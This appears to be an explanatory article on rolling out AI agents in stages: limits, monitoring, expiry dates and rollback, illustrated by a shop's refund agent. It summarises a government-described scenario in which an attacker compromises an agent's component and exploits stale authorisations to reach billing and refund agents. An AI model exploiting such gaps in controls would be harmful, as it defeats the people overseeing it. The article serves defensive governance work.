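At its 2026 conference, AWS presented a four-part strategy: Scope, Know, Bound and Observe. Observe is listed last, but ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) describes the four as components rather than steps. A year earlier, Rittenhouse had said "It's hard to do agentic security if you're not observing it", according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*. On the same panel, his colleague Neha Rungta asked how large a refund a company would let a support agent issue alone, $100 or $200. A company has to set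 that limit before launch, whatever it decides about observation.

### Evidence for the next stage

The programmes are vaguer about when to move on than about where to start:

| Programme | Ready before launch | Added as access widens | Evidence for the next stage | Are limits before monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Least privilege, rate limits, expiring credentials | More access and autonomy | Continuous evaluation | Implied by the chapters, but the conclusion requires both |
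| IMDA | Limits, technical controls, tests | More users, tools and systems | Tests and monitoring | Yes, but findings lead back to the limits |
| GovTech | Limits on users, systems and connections | Central monitoring, then approved connections | Simulated attacks and experience from the first phase | Yes, for central monitoring |
| Dayos | Three tiers, each with its own human check | Possibly some Tier 3 actions | Safeguards that work in real environments | No, both start at launch |
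| MSD | Reviews that depend on the level of agency | Enforcement at the gateway | Enforcement in place | Coarse limits probably, finer enforcement no |
| SANS and AWS guidance | Data limits even for chat agents | Further requirements at each stage | Attack surface minutes, for faster monitoring | Implied |

Neither the Australian Signals Directorate nor IMDA says how many successful tasks would justify wider access. The directorate also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading of this advice, the shop could never let its agent handle customers' orders.

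Stability Solutions, which builds systems for recording and verifying data, has employees check outside messages before its public chat agent reads them. It expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable, but IMDA's account includes no measure of safety or reliability.

The shop can set a threshold with some simple statistics. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake on each refund with probability *p*. The chance that it handles *n* refunds in a row without a serious mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The value of *p* that makes this chance 5% is approximately:

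p ≈ 3/n

If employees check 300 refunds and find no serious mistakes, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below 1%. At 40 refunds a day of up to £50 each, a 1% rate would cost at most £20 a day on average. If employees find one serious mistake in the 300, that limit rises to about 1.6%.

For this to work, someone has to check the refunds directly, because customers rarely complain about receiving too much money. The refunds also have to resemble the ones the agent will handle next. Three hundred refunds for broken kettles are weak evidence of how the agent will handle refunds for coffee machines, and even hundreds of good drafts don't show how it will behave once it can pay people.

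The calculation doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker can wait until the agent has wider access. The developer still needs the malicious test tickets and the nightly script.

### How permissions grow after launch

An agent's access tends to grow even if the company never decides to widen it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that looks up account details. Its owner adds a third-party scheduling component, grants the component broad access when the system starts and doesn't review its permissions properly. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on an old authorisation decision instead of checking each request. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

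In the shop, the growth in the agent's tools would probably look more innocent. The developer adds the courier's tracking service in March, a warehouse system in June and a marketing tool in September. Each addition makes sense on its own, but by the end of the year the agent can combine customers' addresses with a tool that contacts thousands of people.

An agent's access can also grow when the employee it works for gains permissions. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent should inherit at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and that many jobs need less (Observer, *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I*, 2026). But if a support employee moves to finance, an agent that inherits all her permissions gains access to the accounts without anyone deciding that it should. A fixed list of permissions for the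 agent prevents this.

Approvals can also last longer than anyone intended. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, asks its user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. According to IMDA, permission to edit files lasts only for that session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. The riskier operation therefore gets the longer approval. CodeBuddy compensates by asking again if a later command looks suspicious, for example if a command that used to fetch a web page now also writes a file. It therefore relies on monitoring to catch problems that an expiry date would have prevented.

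A company may also forget an agent, for example when an employee builds a pilot, moves to another project and leaves the agent's credentials active. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl". ITPro cites a SANS survey from April 2026 in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities (accounts for software rather than people). That figure doesn't show how many of those accounts nobody uses. Help Net Security cites IBM research from 2025 in which companies with a lot of ungoverned "shadow AI" paid $670,000 more per data breach on average. Those companies may have had weaker security in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

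### Expiry dates and reviews

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of approved agents and their roles to help companies find forgotten pilot deployments. A company using one regularly compares it with the agents that are running, and its systems refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. A registry is much weaker if nobody enforces it, and AWS warns that if a company keeps its tool registry as an ordinary document, agents will go on using tools that no one has reviewed.

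A permission with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so it doesn't last indefinitely if people forget about it. At AWS's highest maturity level, software removes expired tools automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises against letting agents pass on permissions unless there is an expiry timer and a record of who granted what.

One disadvantage of expiry dates is that a useful tool can stop working because the person responsible for it is on holiday. The shop should send a warning two weeks before each permission expires and name a second person who can renew it. It should also avoid renewing all permissions with one click, because people would stop reading the renewal requests, as they do with other approval requests.

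Some changes should trigger a review before the expiry date. IMDA's examples include a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a light process for small prompt changes and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. A model update should get a full review even if no permissions change, because the new model may use them differently. The shop should run each new model in its test system before the model handles live tickets.

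A company can only review the permissions it can see. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will have agents on several clouds and platforms, each with its own controls, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together. She also advised companies to test a cloud provider's controls independently when that provider supplies much of the system. Keeping an agent within one vendor's products, as MSD does by default, makes it easier to govern agents together and to test the controls.

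### Moving back

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reducing an agent's access and autonomy after failures, and keeping earlier versions of the system so that a company can restore one that worked. The company should decide in advance which failures will lead it to restrict the agent or restore an earlier version, because after an incident the people who depend on the agent will have reasons to keep it running.

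In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a long-running model and later restored limited access with monitoring. Because the access limits and the monitoring were introduced at the same time, the episode doesn't show which contributed more to safety.

Moving back can fail for ordinary technical reasons. If the shop withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds, the ten tickets already open may still have valid credentials for up to ten minutes. The payment system should therefore check, before each refund, whether the agent is switched on. If the agent saves authorisation decisions, as in the directorate's example, withdrawing the permission may have no effect until someone clears them.

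Employees also need to be able to take the work back. IMDA warns that people who rely on agents may forget how to do a process manually, which is a problem when an agent malfunctions. The shop could keep a few ordinary refunds for employees each week. It also needs enough staff to handle all the tickets if they suddenly come back, or at least a message telling customers to expect a delay.

### Five stages for the support agent

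The shop could introduce its agent in stages, with the database account, firewall, policy engine and nightly script in place throughout. Employees would handle any refund above the agent's limit.

The logs stay the same throughout because the shop needs a complete record from the start. Employees read everything at first, then monitor less closely once they have evidence about ordinary refunds. Monitoring increases again in the last stage because a false claim can then cost twice as much. The daily total in that stage stays at £2,000, so the higher limit on each order doesn't raise the shop's maximum daily loss. The shop moves to the next stage only after hundreds of cases have been checked, but it can move back after a single serious failure.

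| Stage | Permissions | Call limits | Logging | Monitoring | Move on if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test system | Look up, refund and reply, with invented orders only | The limits of stage 4, so that the developer can test them | Every call and refusal, stored where the agent can't write | The developer reads every run | Every forbidden action fails, including those in malicious test tickets | The agent stays here until the tests pass |
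| 2. Drafts | Read the customer's own orders and draft replies | 20 calls per ticket, ten tickets at a time | The same | An employee checks and sends every draft | 300 drafts in a row contain no serious mistake | A draft contains another customer's data |
| 3. Small refunds | Send replies, and refund up to £20 per order | Stage 2 limits, plus ten refunds a day | The same | An employee checks every refund by the next working day, and gets an alert when the payment system refuses one | 300 refunds in a row contain no serious mistake | A refund goes to the wrong customer, or employees find three mistaken refunds in a week |
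| 4. Normal refunds | Refund up to £50 per order | Stage 2 limits, plus bursts of five, two refunds a minute and 40 a day | The same | Alerts at 25 refunds a day and after any refusal, and a monthly comparison of sampled refunds with returned goods | Estimated losses stay below an agreed figure for three months | Losses exceed that figure, or the agent reaches its quota twice in a week and nobody can explain why |
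| 5. Larger refunds | Refund up to £100 per order | Stage 4 limits, plus a total of £2,000 a day | The same | Stage 4 monitoring, plus software that compares each claim over £50 with delivery and returns records and can hold the payment | A new risk assessment supports a higher limit | The software stops working, or misses false claims in a monthly test |
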